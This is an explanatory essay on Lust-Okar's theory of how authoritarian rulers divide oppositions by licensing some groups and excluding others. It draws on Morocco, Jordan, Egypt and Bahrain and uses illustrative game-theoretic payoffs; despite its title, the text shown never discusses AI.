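# Licensed and Excluded Oppositions: How Selective Legalization Divides a Ruler's Opponents, and Whether an AI Could Do the Same

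## What are licensed and excluded oppositions?

Around 1990, King Hassan II of Morocco, who reigned from 1961 to 1999, allowed socialist and nationalist opposition parties to sit in parliament but barred the Islamist movement Justice and Charity (Al Adl wal Ihsane), which also opposed the government, from forming a party. Many authoritarian rulers have divided their opponents in this way, including Suharto in Indonesia, the apartheid government in South Africa, and Russia's current government.

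The best-known account of how the line between licensed and excluded opponents affects politics comes from the political scientist Ellen Lust-Okar, who later published as Ellen Lust. She set it out in a 2004 article, *Divided They Rule*, and then in *Structuring Conflict in the Arab World*, a book on Morocco, Jordan and Egypt. In the book, Lust-Okar (2005) argued that the rules on who may take part in politics affect how opponents deal with one another as well as with the state. She argued that when a ruler admits some opponents and bans others, the admitted ones have a reason to keep away from the banned ones.

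### Who is in, who is out, and who is merely left alone

A licensed opposition, also called a legal or included opposition, consists of groups that oppose the government and may lawfully organize and compete for office. Its members need not oppose the ruler himself, and in Morocco they generally could not. *Moroccan Islamists* (Mekouar 2010) describes a monarchy that brought in one movement after another once each had accepted the king's supremacy. The communist party was illegal when its leader, Ali Yata, wrote to the king in support of Morocco's claim to the Western Sahara, but by the 1976 municipal elections it was legal and running candidates. So was the new Socialist Union of Popular Forces, although the security services had arrested 5,000 militants of the older socialist party in 1963. An excluded group can therefore gain a license, and the ruler who grants it can presumably take it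 back.

The excluded opposition consists of groups that stand outside formal politics (parties, elections, parliament) because they were banned, were refused a license or rejected the ruler's terms. These causes are hard to separate in the case of Justice and Charity. Masbah (2015) recounts in *The Ongoing Marginalization of Morocco’s Largest Islamist Opposition Group* that the movement dates from 1986 and has never accepted the king's religious authority as "commander of the faithful". It regards Moroccan elections as fraudulent and has said that it will enter formal politics only after serious reform. The state does not recognize the movement and has shown little interest in letting it in.

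Religion does not explain which opponents Morocco licenses and which it excludes. The Justice and Development Party is also Islamist, but its leaders accepted the king's authority. They took part in elections from 1997 and led the government after the 2011 elections.

A tolerated opposition is a group without a license whose activity the ruler permits and can stop at will. Justice and Charity became one. Sakthivel (2014), in *al-Adl wal-Ihsan*, calls it officially banned but tolerated, and attributes the growing leniency partly to its founder, Sheikh Abdessalam Yassine, who criticized the king less in public as he aged. The movement's rejection of violence also helped, as did its social services, which filled gaps the state had left. In some city districts, its members ran underfunded clinics that carried the health ministry's stamp. Yet it had no formal headquarters, and its members usually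 met in private homes. Toleration gave them little protection. Masbah reports that in March 2015 security services arrested one of the movement's trade union leaders on an allegation of adultery and released him when they could not prove it. A tolerated group like this can preach, teach and treat patients, but it is still excluded and cannot stand for parliament.

In this literature, moderates are opponents whose demands are closer to the status quo, and radicals are opponents whose demands are further from it. The terms don't refer to violence or religion. According to Sakthivel, Justice and Charity rejects violence, clandestine activity and foreign money. It still counts as radical because its program would weaken or abolish the monarchy. Licensed groups tend to be moderate and excluded groups tend to be radical, but a ruler could ban a moderate party or license a radical one, because the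 ruler decides who gets a license, while a group's radicalism depends on what it wants.

### The rulers and the Brotherhood

Lust-Okar's three countries have two kinds of ruler. Morocco and Jordan are monarchies in which the king governs, appointing and dismissing governments. He can let parties compete and blame one another without putting his own position to a vote. Moroccans call the king's close circle, the army and the security services together the *makhzen*.

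Egypt is a republic, and its presidents ruled with the help of a party. From 1978 this was the National Democratic Party, which Anwar Sadat founded and Hosni Mubarak inherited. Unlike in Morocco or Jordan, the licensed opposition therefore competes directly with the ruler's own organization, which wins elections with the state behind it.

The Muslim Brotherhood, the largest Islamist movement in the region, began in Egypt in 1928 and has branches or offshoots in many Arab countries. In Mubarak's Egypt it had no license, and the authorities alternately tolerated it and arrested its members. In Jordan it worked openly for decades under King Hussein. The same movement could be an outsider in one country and an insider in another, which is partly why the region is useful for studying the effect of legal status. Justice and Charity is not a branch of the Brotherhood. Yassine came out of Moroccan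 Sufism, the mystical tradition in Islam, and thought that Sayyid Qutb, the Brotherhood's most famous radical writer, cared too much about politics and too little about the inner life.

### Three structures of contestation

Lust-Okar's term for the rules on which opponents may take part in formal politics is the structure of contestation. A ruler creates one, as she explains in the chapter *Structures of Contestation* (2005), by setting up institutions and applying policies selectively, and the structures differ according to where he draws the line between legal and illegal groups. Ghosn (2009), in *Ellen Lust-Okar, Structuring Conflict in the Arab World*, a review of the book, lists the three ideal types that result:

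- In an inclusive unified structure, all opponents may take part, under controls that the ruler sets. Jordan in the early 1990s is the nearest example: Islamists, leftists and nationalists could all organize and run.
- In an exclusive unified structure, no opponents may take part. In Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser the only lawful political organization was the state's own.
- In a divided structure, some opponents may take part and others may not, as in Hassan II's Morocco.

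A structure is unified when every opponent has the same legal standing, even if that standing is a ban. Total prohibition and near-total admission look like opposite policies, but both are unified, so they fall on the same side of the main distinction. The term is awkward because it describes the rules and not the opponents, who may loathe one another under any of the three structures.

They would be far apart on most other scales. The political scientist Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* sorts regimes by how much public opposition they permit and how many people may take part in politics. Lust-Okar used Dahl's diagram, according to the review essay *Rethinking authoritarian institutions, rules and procedures* (2006), but she also asked how evenly a ruler grants that permission. On her account, politics should differ between a country that gives every group a little room and one that gives some groups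 a lot and the rest none, even if both permit about the same amount of opposition overall.

### The puzzle of the quiet opposition

The difference should appear when an economic crisis drags on. Arab governments faced many such crises. After American interest rates jumped in 1979, a debt crisis hit Egypt, Morocco, Tunisia and Jordan, and their governments turned to international lenders, who attached conditions to their loans. *Authoritarianism, economic liberalization, and the roots of the 2011 uprisings*, from the Transnational Institute, a research group in Amsterdam, dates Morocco's first program under such conditions to 1983, Jordan's to 1989 and Egypt's to 1991.

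As economic crises went on, some oppositions pressed their political demands harder. Others protested early and then fell quiet just as discontent was rising. Their silence is surprising because lasting hardship would be expected to make opposition leaders bolder. More people are angry, so large protests are easier to gather, and a government short of money has less to spend on buying off opponents.

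Lust-Okar rejected the simplest explanation for why some opponents stayed quiet, which is that they were weak. Morocco's parties and unions had operated openly since the early 1970s and had members and influence. In a passage of her 2004 article that Mekouar quotes, she described them as "capable of mobilizing the masses but unwilling to do so", and she wanted to explain why they were unwilling.

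Earlier scholars had looked to the nature of the economic crisis, the strength of civil society, the type of regime and the contentment of elites. Ghosn reports that Lust-Okar concluded none of these could predict when opposition leaders would push for reform, and her cases suggest why. Jordan and Morocco were both monarchies, but their oppositions behaved differently. Egypt was a presidential republic under both Sadat and Mubarak, but its opposition's behavior changed from one to the other. Morocco's civil society was strong by regional standards, yet Morocco was one of the places where the legal opposition went quiet.

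In her reading, the structure of contestation did match the behavior. The table gives her coding of the five rulers as Ghosn summarizes it, with their years in power added.

| Ruler | Structure of contestation | Opposition as a crisis dragged on |
|---|---|---|
| Hussein, Jordan (1952–1999) | Unified | More willing to challenge the ruler |
| Nasser, Egypt (1956–1970) | Unified | More willing to challenge the ruler |
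| Sadat, Egypt (1970–1981) | Unified | More willing to challenge the ruler |
| Hassan II, Morocco (1961–1999) | Divided | Legal groups unwilling to challenge the ruler |
| Mubarak, Egypt (1981–2011) | Divided | Legal groups unwilling to challenge the ruler |

Jordan's single entry covers two very different periods, since Hussein banned parties for decades and then admitted nearly all of them. Both periods count as unified, and the book uses Jordan as the contrast to Morocco. The Egyptian rows provide much of the evidence, because the structure changes while the country stays the same. But the pattern covers only five rulers in three countries, and much besides party law changed in Egypt between the 1960s and the 1990s. Some of the codings are also debatable, such as Sadat's, since he began to license parties in the late 1970s.

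The third column also simplifies, because legal groups in a divided structure do protest. In *Opposition Dynamics in Divided SoCs* (SoC is her abbreviation for structure of contestation), Lust-Okar describes them pressing their demands early in a crisis, when they can mobilize on their own with little effort or risk, and often sitting out the later stages, when the excluded groups have gained strength. A count of protests over a whole decade could therefore miss the pattern. The count needs to record when each protest happened and distinguish a legal party marching alone from joint mobilization, meaning protest or pressure by licensed and excluded groups together.

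### Rewards, punishments and rules

Most earlier work on how authoritarian rulers handle their opponents dealt with two tools. A ruler can punish an opponent or co-opt him, which means giving him benefits or a position in return for restraint. Lust-Okar accepted that rulers do both, and wrote that they choose whom to appease with ministries and whom to throw into prison. But an account built on these tools alone treats politics as a series of separate dealings between the ruler and each opponent. On this account, if a party goes quiet, the ruler must have co-opted or frightened it.

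In the chapter *The Manipulation of Political Opposition* (2005), Lust-Okar objected that politics rarely involves only two players. Opponents compete with each other for followers and resources, sometimes need each other's help, and watch each other closely. She acknowledged that Aristotle had already noted that a tyrant can keep his subjects busy fighting among themselves, and that a French writer of 1588 had accused Catherine de Medici of ruling by setting one faction against another. But she complained that modern research on protest had not examined how rulers create this competition. To know when opposition leaders will bring people into the streets, she argued, one has to look at their relations with the state and with rival opponents, and at the state's ability to manipulate both.

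She also had to persuade colleagues that written rules matter in a dictatorship. In the book's *Introduction* (2005) she observed that scholars of democracy compare electoral systems down to the details of voter registration, while scholars of autocracy compare the personalities of dictators. The usual excuse for neglecting the rules was that an autocrat can change or ignore any of them. That is true, but a party deciding whether to join a demonstration still has to consider the current rules, and a ruler who finds them useful has little reason to change them.

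In this theory, rulers still use rewards and punishments, but the structure of contestation affects how they use them. In *Formal SoCs and Informal Political Manipulation* (2005), Lust-Okar argued that rulers with unified structures try to strengthen moderates of opposing ideologies and co-opt the radicals, so that everyone's demands stay close to the status quo. Rulers with divided structures instead let the radicals grow stronger and do not co-opt them. This policy, which looks like a mistake on the older view, makes sense only if the legal parties react to a strong illegal radical group in a way that helps the ruler.

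An earlier book from the late 1980s, Dawisha and I. William Zartman's *Beyond Coercion*, collected studies of why Arab states had lasted when so many observers had predicted their collapse. Drawing on countries including Morocco, Egypt and Tunisia, Zartman argued that an opposition can support the state, rather than simply being bought or broken by the ruler. In his view, government and opposition each pursue their own interests within the system, and both reinforce it by playing their separate roles. Some Moroccan parties treated a spell in opposition as a kind of reserve duty, waiting for the king to call on them.

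Zartman thus explained stability partly by what oppositions do of their own accord, and he denied that either side was using the other. Lust-Okar gave the ruler a much larger part, since he decides which groups may play a role at all, and she also considered the groups he excludes. Zartman argued that a loyal party holds back because opposition within the system suits it, and Lust-Okar added that the party is also wary of Justice and Charity, an excluded group.

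## How could licensing some opponents keep them apart from the rest?

Lust-Okar argued that the leaders of a licensed party keep away from the excluded group because they expect the ruler to punish them much harder for a protest that the group joins than for one they hold alone. On her account, they need not dislike the group, and may even want some of the same reforms.

She developed the idea as a formal model, a simplified game in which each player picks the action with the best result for them, given what the others are likely to do. Posusney (2005), in *The Middle East's Democracy Deficit in Comparative Perspective*, summarizes a revised version of *Divided They Rule*. The model assumes that an economic crisis stirs up opposition and that opposition leaders try to turn popular anger to political advantage. It also assumes that only the ruler, whom voters cannot remove, can expand or restrict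 legal competition. The model therefore takes the anger as given and concerns which leaders use it, when in a crisis they do so, and with whom.

### The bargain behind a license

In the book's *Conclusion* (2005), Lust-Okar lists what groups admitted to formal politics can do: form a party, open offices, publish a newspaper, and call a conference. These privileges are modest, but a banned group has to do without them or act in secret, and a group that has them for years comes to depend on them.

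In return, the licensed group commits to keeping the regime stable. Lust-Okar writes that it may express its political demands, but the ruler penalizes it if it mobilizes "unruly" demonstrations. So a licensed party can protest and keep its license if it stays within bounds that both sides understand.

Those bounds are harder to keep when a licensed party joins with an excluded group, because the group brings followers the party doesn't control and raises demands the party has agreed not to raise. The party can choose a march's date, route and slogans, but it can't easily choose who joins. Joint mobilization is therefore riskier for a licensed party than acting alone, which is the argument's central premise.

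The ruler can punish the party in two ways. He can take away its license, which leaves it no better off than the group it marched with. Posusney stresses this threat, arguing that included parties give up the extra strength of a coalition because they fear being shut out themselves. He can also arrest the party's leaders and break up its meetings. Lust-Okar writes that moderates who destabilize the system face greater repression.

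The bargain holds only if the ruler keeps his side of it. If he jailed a licensed party's leaders however carefully they behaved, they would gain nothing by restraint and might as well join forces with the excluded. Lust-Okar writes in her conclusion that authoritarian leaders "not only make the rules, they play by them as well". The party must believe that the ruler will usually leave its orderly protests alone and usually punish protests it holds with excluded groups, even if he can't be trusted in general.

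### Why the excluded would rather join than start

An excluded group has no license to lose, and the ruler already punishes it heavily for most of what it does in public. Lust-Okar assumes that the ruler punishes it less when it mobilizes alongside legal opponents than when it acts alone. That seems plausible, because police who would clear a banned movement off the street within minutes may hesitate over a crowd that includes members of parliament, and they will struggle to tell who belongs to which group. The excluded group therefore has much less to lose from a joint march than the licensed party does.

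The last premise is that the excluded gain strength as a crisis goes on. Ghosn explains in her review that licensed parties have to balance the ruler's restrictions against popular dissatisfaction, while illegal groups are better able to benefit from that dissatisfaction. A party that has spent three years negotiating subsidies with the government has little to offer people who have lost patience with the government, and a group that never negotiated looks better by comparison.

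Lust-Okar describes a stage that excluded opponents reach as they grow stronger, when radical leaders will join a protest already under way but will not yet start one. Whether they protest at this stage depends on whether the licensed party does, because otherwise they have no protest to join.

### A worked example

Some simple numbers show how these premises fit together. They are an illustration and are not Lust-Okar's figures.

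Suppose a political reform is worth 10 to a licensed party. The party has a 0.3 chance of winning the reform if it protests alone, and a 0.5 chance if an excluded group joins in, because the crowd is bigger. It loses 1 to effort and minor harassment if it protests alone, but 8 if it protests with the excluded group, because the ruler treats a joint protest as a breach of the bargain. If it stays home, it gains and loses nothing.

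- Protest alone: 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2.
- Joint protest: 0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3.

The party would like to protest alone, but it can't be sure of staying alone. Call the chance that the excluded group joins *q*. The party's expected payoff from calling a protest is then

(1 − *q*) × 2 + *q* × (−3) = 2 − 5*q*.

This is above zero only while *q* is below 0.4. The party therefore marches if it thinks the excluded group has a one-in-four chance of turning up, but stays at home if it thinks the chance is one in two, even though its members are just as angry and value the reform just as much.

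The excluded group's side of the example shows why *q* rises. Suppose the group wants its prisoners released, values this at 10, and knows that a licensed party marching alone would not ask for it. If the group protested on its own, it would have a 0.2 chance of success and lose 9 either way, for a net result of 2 − 9 = −7. If it joined the licensed party's march, it would lose only 4. Early in the crisis it can bring few people, so its presence leaves the chance of success at 0.3. Joining would yield 3 − 4 = −1, so it stays away. Later it can bring enough people to fill a square, which raises the chance to 0.5. Joining now yields 5 − 4 = 1, so it joins, though it would still be worse off marching on its own. The licensed party doesn't know exactly how strong the excluded group is, so it can't tell when the group will be ready to join and has to work with a probability.

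Now suppose a joint protest lowers the party's payoff by 1, the same as a protest held alone. Lust-Okar assumes this of a unified structure, in which the ruler imposes no special penalty for protesting alongside excluded groups. Joint protest then yields 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, and the expected payoff becomes 2 + 2*q*, which rises with the chance that others join. The table shows the same party over the course of a crisis under both sets of rules.

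| Chance that the other group joins | Payoff from protesting, divided structure | Payoff from protesting, unified structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | −1 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | −2.5 | 3.8 |

At the start of the crisis, the party protests under both systems, so an observer could not tell them apart. By the end, the party in the divided structure has stopped protesting, while the party in the unified structure has more reason to protest than ever. The two columns differ only in the penalty for joint protest, and the goals, the size of the crowds and the odds of success are the same in both.

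### Why moderates keep going in a unified structure

In *Dynamics of Opposition in Unified SoCs* (2005), Lust-Okar says that in a unified structure, where the ruler has either admitted all his opponents or banned them all, opponents ask for more as the government weakens, as conventional wisdom holds. She reasons that admitted parties can march together without crossing an agreed boundary when all are admitted, and that no group has legal status to lose when all are banned.

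The example above fits the first kind, where a party loses little by protesting. Under a total ban every group loses a lot, so suppose that the moderate party loses 4 whether or not anyone joins. It can expect 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1 from protesting alone and 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 from protesting jointly. The party now protests only if it thinks others are more likely than not to join, whereas the licensed party in a divided structure protests only while it expects to be alone. This helps to explain why Lust-Okar groups total prohibition with near-total admission. Protest should be much rarer under the ban, especially early on, but under both sets of rules a stronger radical group makes a moderate party more willing to protest.

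Moderates have another reason to persist. Their demands are closer to the status quo, so a ruler under pressure gives up less by granting them, and moderates expect him to do so before he gives the radicals anything. Each additional radical in the street makes that concession more attractive to him. Lust-Okar concludes that, other things being equal, moderates should keep escalating until the ruler grants their demands.

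The coalition need not last beyond that point. Once the ruler has met the moderates' demands, the moderates have little reason to keep protesting for the radicals' sake, and the radicals may expect this. Lust-Okar's claim about unified structures is therefore about whether groups with different aims will press a ruler together for a time.

### Early protest, then silence

The premises explain the pattern Lust-Okar describes in divided structures: licensed parties protest early in a crisis and withdraw as the excluded grow, while popular anger is still rising. They should withdraw even if the ruler has not met their demands. Mekouar, paraphrasing the 2004 article, reports that loyal parties become less willing to push for reform even then, because the consequences of destabilizing the system have become too severe. A party that stops protesting after the king grants its demands is behaving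 as it would in a unified structure, so a test of the theory requires cases in which the demands remain unmet, anger remains high and the party stops anyway.

Mekouar also writes that when Hassan II faced popular mobilization, he gave loyal groups a limited role in government but did not let them organize street protests. Such concessions make the prediction harder to check, because a party that stops protesting after receiving two ministries may have stopped out of fear, in return for the ministries, or both.

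If this reasoning is right, the kind of protest should change too. A licensed party that fears outsiders will join its protests has reason to prefer actions they can't easily enter, such as a speech in parliament, a petition, a walkout by its deputies or a strike confined to its own union. A party that chooses these actions may still oppose the government's policies. Posusney points out that "moderation" in Lust-Okar's work refers only to the demands a group raises in a given tactical situation, and that its long-term goals stay the same. In the model, opponents keep their views, so a party that has been silent for years could take up its old demands as soon as the risk of joint protest fell.

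The prediction is less secure, however, if a long crisis weakens the government as well as strengthening the excluded, as Lust-Okar herself assumes when she writes about unified structures. Suppose that in the example the chance of success rises to 0.4 for a protest held alone and to 0.7 for a joint one. Protest alone now yields 3 and joint protest −1, so the party protests as long as *q*, the excluded group's chance of joining, is below 0.75. It therefore still protests if *q* has meanwhile risen from 0.2 to 0.6. Once the chance of winning jointly passes 0.8, joint protest is worthwhile even at a cost of 8, and the party no longer has any reason to withdraw.

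So licensed parties go quiet only if the likelihood that the excluded will join them grows faster than the likelihood of winning. That seems a fair assumption in a slow economic decline with the army and police intact, but not in a sudden collapse of the ruler's authority, when the same premises imply that licensed parties will join the excluded. The severity of the punishment may also change in either direction, since a failing government may be unable to carry out its threats and a frightened one may carry them out more savagely.

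### The fear of what the radicals would do

The licensed party may fear the excluded group as well as the ruler. If a joint protest succeeds, the excluded radicals may take it over and install a government that leaves the moderate party worse off than before.

Lust-Okar discussed this fear at greater length in *Missing the Third Wave*, published under the name Lust (2011). She asked why Arab governments had resisted the wave of democratization that swept Latin America, Eastern Europe and parts of Africa. She argued that secular opponents of Arab rulers often preferred the "devil they knew" to an Islamist government, and that rulers encouraged this preference. Many secular politicians began to call for slow reform because they were weaker than the Islamists and reasoned that if they lost one free election, the winners might never hold another.

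Secular opponents who kept apart from Islamists had precedents in mind. Secular Iranians helped Islamists overthrow the Shah in 1979, and the new government then repressed the secularists. In Syria, secular and Islamist opponents began by challenging the regime together, but the conflict became a short, deadly war between Islamists and the state. In Algeria, the army overturned the 1991 parliamentary elections when the Islamic Salvation Front was winning, and part of the secular opposition supported the army.

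Lust gives several reasons why banning a movement makes others more afraid of it. A banned movement publishes no membership rolls and holds no open rallies, so its rivals can only guess at its strength, and a guess based on what they saw ten years earlier is unreliable. Repression drives some members towards a more radical wing, which attacks the movement's moderates for achieving nothing. Small militant groups use violence to appear stronger than they are. In Egypt, polls found that the vast majority of the public did not support such violence, yet many Egyptians saw Islamic activism as an unprecedented threat to society.

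The ban also makes the movement's intentions harder to judge. Leaders of most movements speak differently to their followers than to possible allies. Politicians who sit on committees with these leaders learn to discount their fiery speeches, but those who rarely meet them may take the speeches at face value. Even where a secular party had private contacts with moderate Islamists, it could not be sure that those moderates spoke for the movement or would remain in charge of it.

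Unlike the fear of punishment, this fear lowers the value the party places on success. Suppose the party thinks the excluded group would capture one in five successful joint protests, and values that outcome at −10, as far below the status quo as reform is above it. A joint success is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average instead of 10. In the divided structure, joint protest now yields 0.5 × 6 − 8 = −5, and the party withdraws when *q* reaches about 0.29 instead of 0.4. In the unified structure, joint protest yields 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2, exactly what the party gets by acting alone, so it no longer cares whether the other group joins.

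Fear of capture can therefore reduce cooperation under any rules. But with no extra penalty, the party in this example would have to expect capture in more than two out of five successes before the prospect of others joining in could deter it from acting.

Lust argued that this fear depends on the law, but also on a region's history and on how far the ruler claims to govern in the name of Islam. A secular regime can present itself as a barrier against Islamist rule, but a king who already enforces much of what the Islamists want, as in Saudi Arabia, can't do so convincingly, and his secular opponents have less to lose from a change. She classified Egypt's government around 1980 as secular and Morocco's as resting its legitimacy partly on Islam, though both excluded Islamists. If her argument is right, Morocco's secular parties should have feared capture less than Egypt's did, and punishment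 would have to explain more of Morocco's pattern.

Lust thought democratic opponents could fear any group that they believed might join them and then break the bargain, not only Islamists. She gave the communists in Europe after the Second World War as another case. The model is similarly general and applies to any excluded group whose intentions the licensed party doubts.

### Why a ruler might want stronger radicals

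Lust-Okar argued that a ruler who licenses some opponents and excludes others might let the most hostile ones grow. The example shows why he might do so, even though common sense suggests weakening them first.

In a unified structure, stronger radicals make joint protest more likely to succeed, which gives the moderates more reason to protest, so the ruler tries to co-opt the radicals. The rival moderates he builds up, such as a mild Islamist party and a mild socialist one, want opposite things and will find it hard to agree on a common program.

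In a divided structure, the radicals' strength deters the licensed parties. When *q* is 0.3 in the example, the licensed party still expects to gain 0.5 by protesting, so it protests. If the ruler lets the excluded group hold more meetings and recruit in the universities, and *q* rises to 0.5, the party's expected payoff falls to −0.5 and it doesn't protest. The ruler has stopped the protest without arresting anyone from the licensed party or conceding anything to it. In a unified structure, the same leniency would have raised the moderates' payoff from 2.6 to 3.

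A ruler can keep a group banned and still strengthen it by tolerating it, which lets the group grow without giving it a stake in the system.

This is also why the ruler does not co-opt the excluded radicals. Co-opted radicals would have their own reason to avoid unruly protests, so the licensed parties would have less reason to fear acting alongside them. The radicals would also look less frightening, because by bargaining with the ruler for benefits they would have shown that they can make a deal and keep it. The ruler needs the licensed parties to keep seeing the excluded group as hostile and unpredictable.

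The strategy is dangerous because it works only while the excluded group is strong enough to spoil a licensed protest but too weak to mount its own. In the example that range is wide, since the group would gain by acting alone only if its chance of success were above 0.9, but a ruler has no such figure. If he misjudges and the group becomes too strong, it can protest without the licensed party, and that party's silence does little to protect him. Lust writes that Sadat released Islamists from prison and that they grew stronger without becoming loyal, which eventually contributed to his assassination in 1981.

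It is also hard to prove that a ruler followed this strategy on purpose. A radical movement may grow because the police can't stop it, because the state has left a gap in social services, or because arresting a popular preacher would cause riots. From outside, all of these would look much like deliberate leniency. It would suggest intent if the ruler relaxed pressure on the excluded groups when the licensed parties became troublesome and tightened it when those parties fell quiet.

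Posusney observes that a divided structure can also moderate the groups it excludes. She cites Carrie Rosefsky Wickham's work on Egyptian Islamists who left the Muslim Brotherhood. The prospect of taking part in party politics gave them a reason to soften their program. Hoping for a license can restrain a group much as fear of losing one does. But the more a ruler lets excluded groups believe they might be admitted, the less he can rely on them to frighten the licensed ones.

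### How much depends on punishment

The table shows how severe the licensed party's penalty for a joint protest has to be. It varies only that penalty and keeps the example's other original values.

| Cost of a joint protest | Payoff from a joint protest | What the party does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Protests, and welcomes company |
| 3 | 2 | Protests, and does not care who joins |
| 4 | 1 | Protests, though it would rather be alone |
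| 8 | −3 | Stays at home once *q* reaches 0.4 |
| 12 | −7 | Stays at home once *q* reaches about 0.22 |

A mild penalty for joint protest changes the party's preferences but not its conduct. At a cost of 4, four times the cost of acting alone, the party would prefer that the excluded stay away, but it marches even if it is certain they will come. The expectation that they will join keeps the party at home only when the cost exceeds 5, its expected gain from joint protest (0.5 × 10). A ruler who wants to stop the party from protesting therefore has to threaten something worse than a fine or a lost subsidy, unless the party cares a great deal about those or expects little from protest. The phrase "divide and rule" tends to hide this, because it suggests that legalizing some groups and not others is enough to divide them.

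Punishing joint protest harshly is not enough either. Suppose the ruler imposes a penalty of 8 on the party for any protest, with or without the excluded. The party's payoff is then −5 if it protests alone and −3 if it protests jointly. It stays at home for now, but if it ever does protest, it will want as many allies as it can find. To keep the two groups apart, the ruler has to be lenient when the party protests alone. He has another reason to allow such protests. Ghosn notes that a licensed party that mobilizes early can relieve popular pressure without creating disorder that outsiders could exploit.

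The penalty will be heavier for some licensed parties than for others. Mekouar objects that Lust-Okar lumps together two kinds of loyal opposition in Morocco: groups that the palace had already co-opted and that were no longer very vocal, and vocal groups still negotiating their way in. A party with ministers, subsidies and jobs for its members has much to lose. A newly licensed party may face a penalty of 4 for a joint protest where the older party faces 8, and in the example the new party would then march regardless of who else did. But a newcomer may also hold back because it hopes for ministries later. The model doesn't show which effect is larger because it has one licensed party with one set of payoffs, while a ruler who keeps admitting new parties will face several sets at once.

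Punishment is also hard to observe when the threat of it works. If licensed parties believe the threat, they avoid joint protests, and the ruler seldom has to carry it out. If he never punishes a licensed party, the threat might be fully effective or might not exist. Evidence for the theory therefore has to come from an earlier occasion when a party defied the threat and was punished, from party leaders' own accounts of why they called off a march, or from a change in the rules followed by a change in behavior.

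Rulers can also split an opposition by gentler means, such as appointing some of its politicians to the cabinet. Arriola, DeVaro and Meng (2021) studied this strategy in *Democratic Subversion* and found that its effect grew with each opposition appointment made before an election. They stress that it does not rely on coercion, repression or open rule-breaking, so it is available in democracies too. But a cabinet post brings an individual politician over to the government's side, whereas Lust-Okar's licensed party stays in opposition and keeps its demands. In her account, the party avoids the excluded opponents largely because it expects severe punishment if it marches with them.

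## What laws let a ruler license some parties and shut out others?

A ruler who wants to divide his opponents by law needs a rule for admitting parties and a way to remove them later. Bahrain, a Gulf monarchy whose Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population, put both in *Law No. 26 of 2005 on Political Societies*, which the state's Legislation and Legal Opinion Commission publishes with later amendments. Bahrain bans political parties in name, so the law calls them societies, but they have had programs, run candidates and won seats.

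### Getting a license

The founders of a political society in Bahrain apply to the minister of justice. He has sixty days to announce its registration, or fifteen days from receiving any extra documents he asks for, and his silence counts as a refusal. The founders can appeal a refusal to the High Civil Court, which must rule within sixty days. Their application must include their names and copies of their identity cards, so they have to identify themselves to the government before they know whether it will let them organize. Other rulers leave the decision to a committee, as Egypt's did under Law 40 of 1977.

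A refused group may not do politics in its own name, but it can try to carry on as a charity or a religious circle under other rules. The 2005 law allows this because it does not count groups with purely religious, social, cultural or professional aims as political societies. A ruler can therefore keep a refused group out of elections while tolerating its other work, as in Morocco, where Justice and Charity could run clinics but could not field candidates.

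Article 4 sets the conditions for a society's founding "or its continuation", so a society must keep meeting them after it registers. It needs at least 50 founders, a threshold that keeps almost nobody out. Russia, by contrast, requires a party to have branches in at least half of the country's regions, which is hard for a party with a local following or few organizers. Thresholds leave officials less discretion than the other conditions do, and a group can meet them by recruiting, but officials still decide which signatures and branches are genuine.

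The same article bars societies from being based on sect, class, region or occupation, and from discriminating by origin, language or religion. Whether a party breaks these rules depends largely on how the minister interprets its program and membership. Al-Wefaq, an Islamist society with a Shia following, operated under the law for about a decade and, according to Middle East Eye's *'Final nail in the coffin of reform'*, won more than 60 percent of the vote in the 2010 parliamentary elections. Such a ban is useful to a ruler even when he doesn't enforce it, because a party that is open to a charge of sectarianism from its first day knows he could bring that charge at any time.

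A society's aims must also not conflict with Islamic law as a main source of legislation, or with the "national constants" on which Bahrain's system of government rests. A group can meet this loyalty condition by changing its position, much as Morocco's communists did, but a group that wants a republic would have to give up its main demand. The wording is vague enough for the minister to decide either way on groups in between, such as one that wants the king to reign without governing.

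Article 4 also bars a society from associating or cooperating with any party, group or individual hostile to the principles of the constitution. This bears directly on Lust-Okar's argument, because Bahrain wrote something close to a ban on joint mobilization into the license.

### Barring candidates and withholding money

A ruler can also leave a party alone and decide which people may run. In Iran, the Guardian Council, half of whose members the Supreme Leader appoints, judges would-be candidates one by one. In Bahrain, *Law No. (25) of 2018* bars whole categories of people from running for the elected lower house, including the leaders and members of any society that a court has dissolved for a flagrant violation of the constitution or any law, and anyone who deliberately disrupted parliamentary life by giving up a seat.

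The official English translation refers to "present" leaders and members, although a dissolved society has none. The ministry applied the bar to former members. Human Rights Watch (2022) found that the bar kept at least 12 former opposition figures out of the November 2018 election, and that many others didn't try to run because they expected to be barred. CIVICUS Lens' *Bahrain*, from an international alliance of civil society groups, estimates that between 6,000 and 11,000 people could not run in 2022.

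The clause on giving up a seat is unusual because it penalizes leaving the system, which makes it hard for an opposition that has accepted a license to withdraw later. Bahraini lawyers and activists told Human Rights Watch that they believed it targeted lawmakers who had resigned or boycotted their posts in protest.

A ruler can also use funding rules to put pressure on a party without banning it. Under Article 14 of the 2005 law, the state gives societies financial support according to set criteria and as its budget allows. Societies may not take money from abroad, and anyone who accepts it for them risks up to a year in prison. An opposition society therefore has to rely on its members, local donors and the government it opposes. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court excluded the far-right party Die Heimat from state funding for six years in January 2024 but left it free to run for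 office.

### Taking a license away

Bahrain's minister of justice has to sue in the High Civil Court to dissolve a society. Under the current wording, from *Law No. (34) of 2014*, the court may suspend a society for up to three months if it violates the constitution, any law or its own internal rules. The court may dissolve the society and dispose of its funds if the violation is serious, or if the society fails to correct a lesser one while suspended.

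Both of Bahrain's main opposition societies lost their licenses this way. In July 2016, a court dissolved al-Wefaq over accusations that included "harbouring terrorism" and encouraging protests that could set off sectarian strife. Bahrain Mirror (2018), an opposition news site, reported that the country's highest court upheld the closure on February 19, 2018. Al-Wefaq's leader, Ali Salman, arrested in December 2014, was still in prison in October 2026, according to Bahrain Mirror.

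The other society was Wa'ad, a secular group of the left. The ministry began proceedings against it in March 2017, and a court dissolved it that May. Amnesty International's *Bahrain* (2019) describes Wa'ad as committed to non-violence and reports that the authorities prosecuted it for calling men sentenced to death "national martyrs". According to Americans for Democracy & Human Rights in Bahrain (ADHRB), an advocacy group, the ministry also accused Wa'ad of supporting al-Wefaq and, after the society said the country was in a constitutional crisis, of inciting terrorism.

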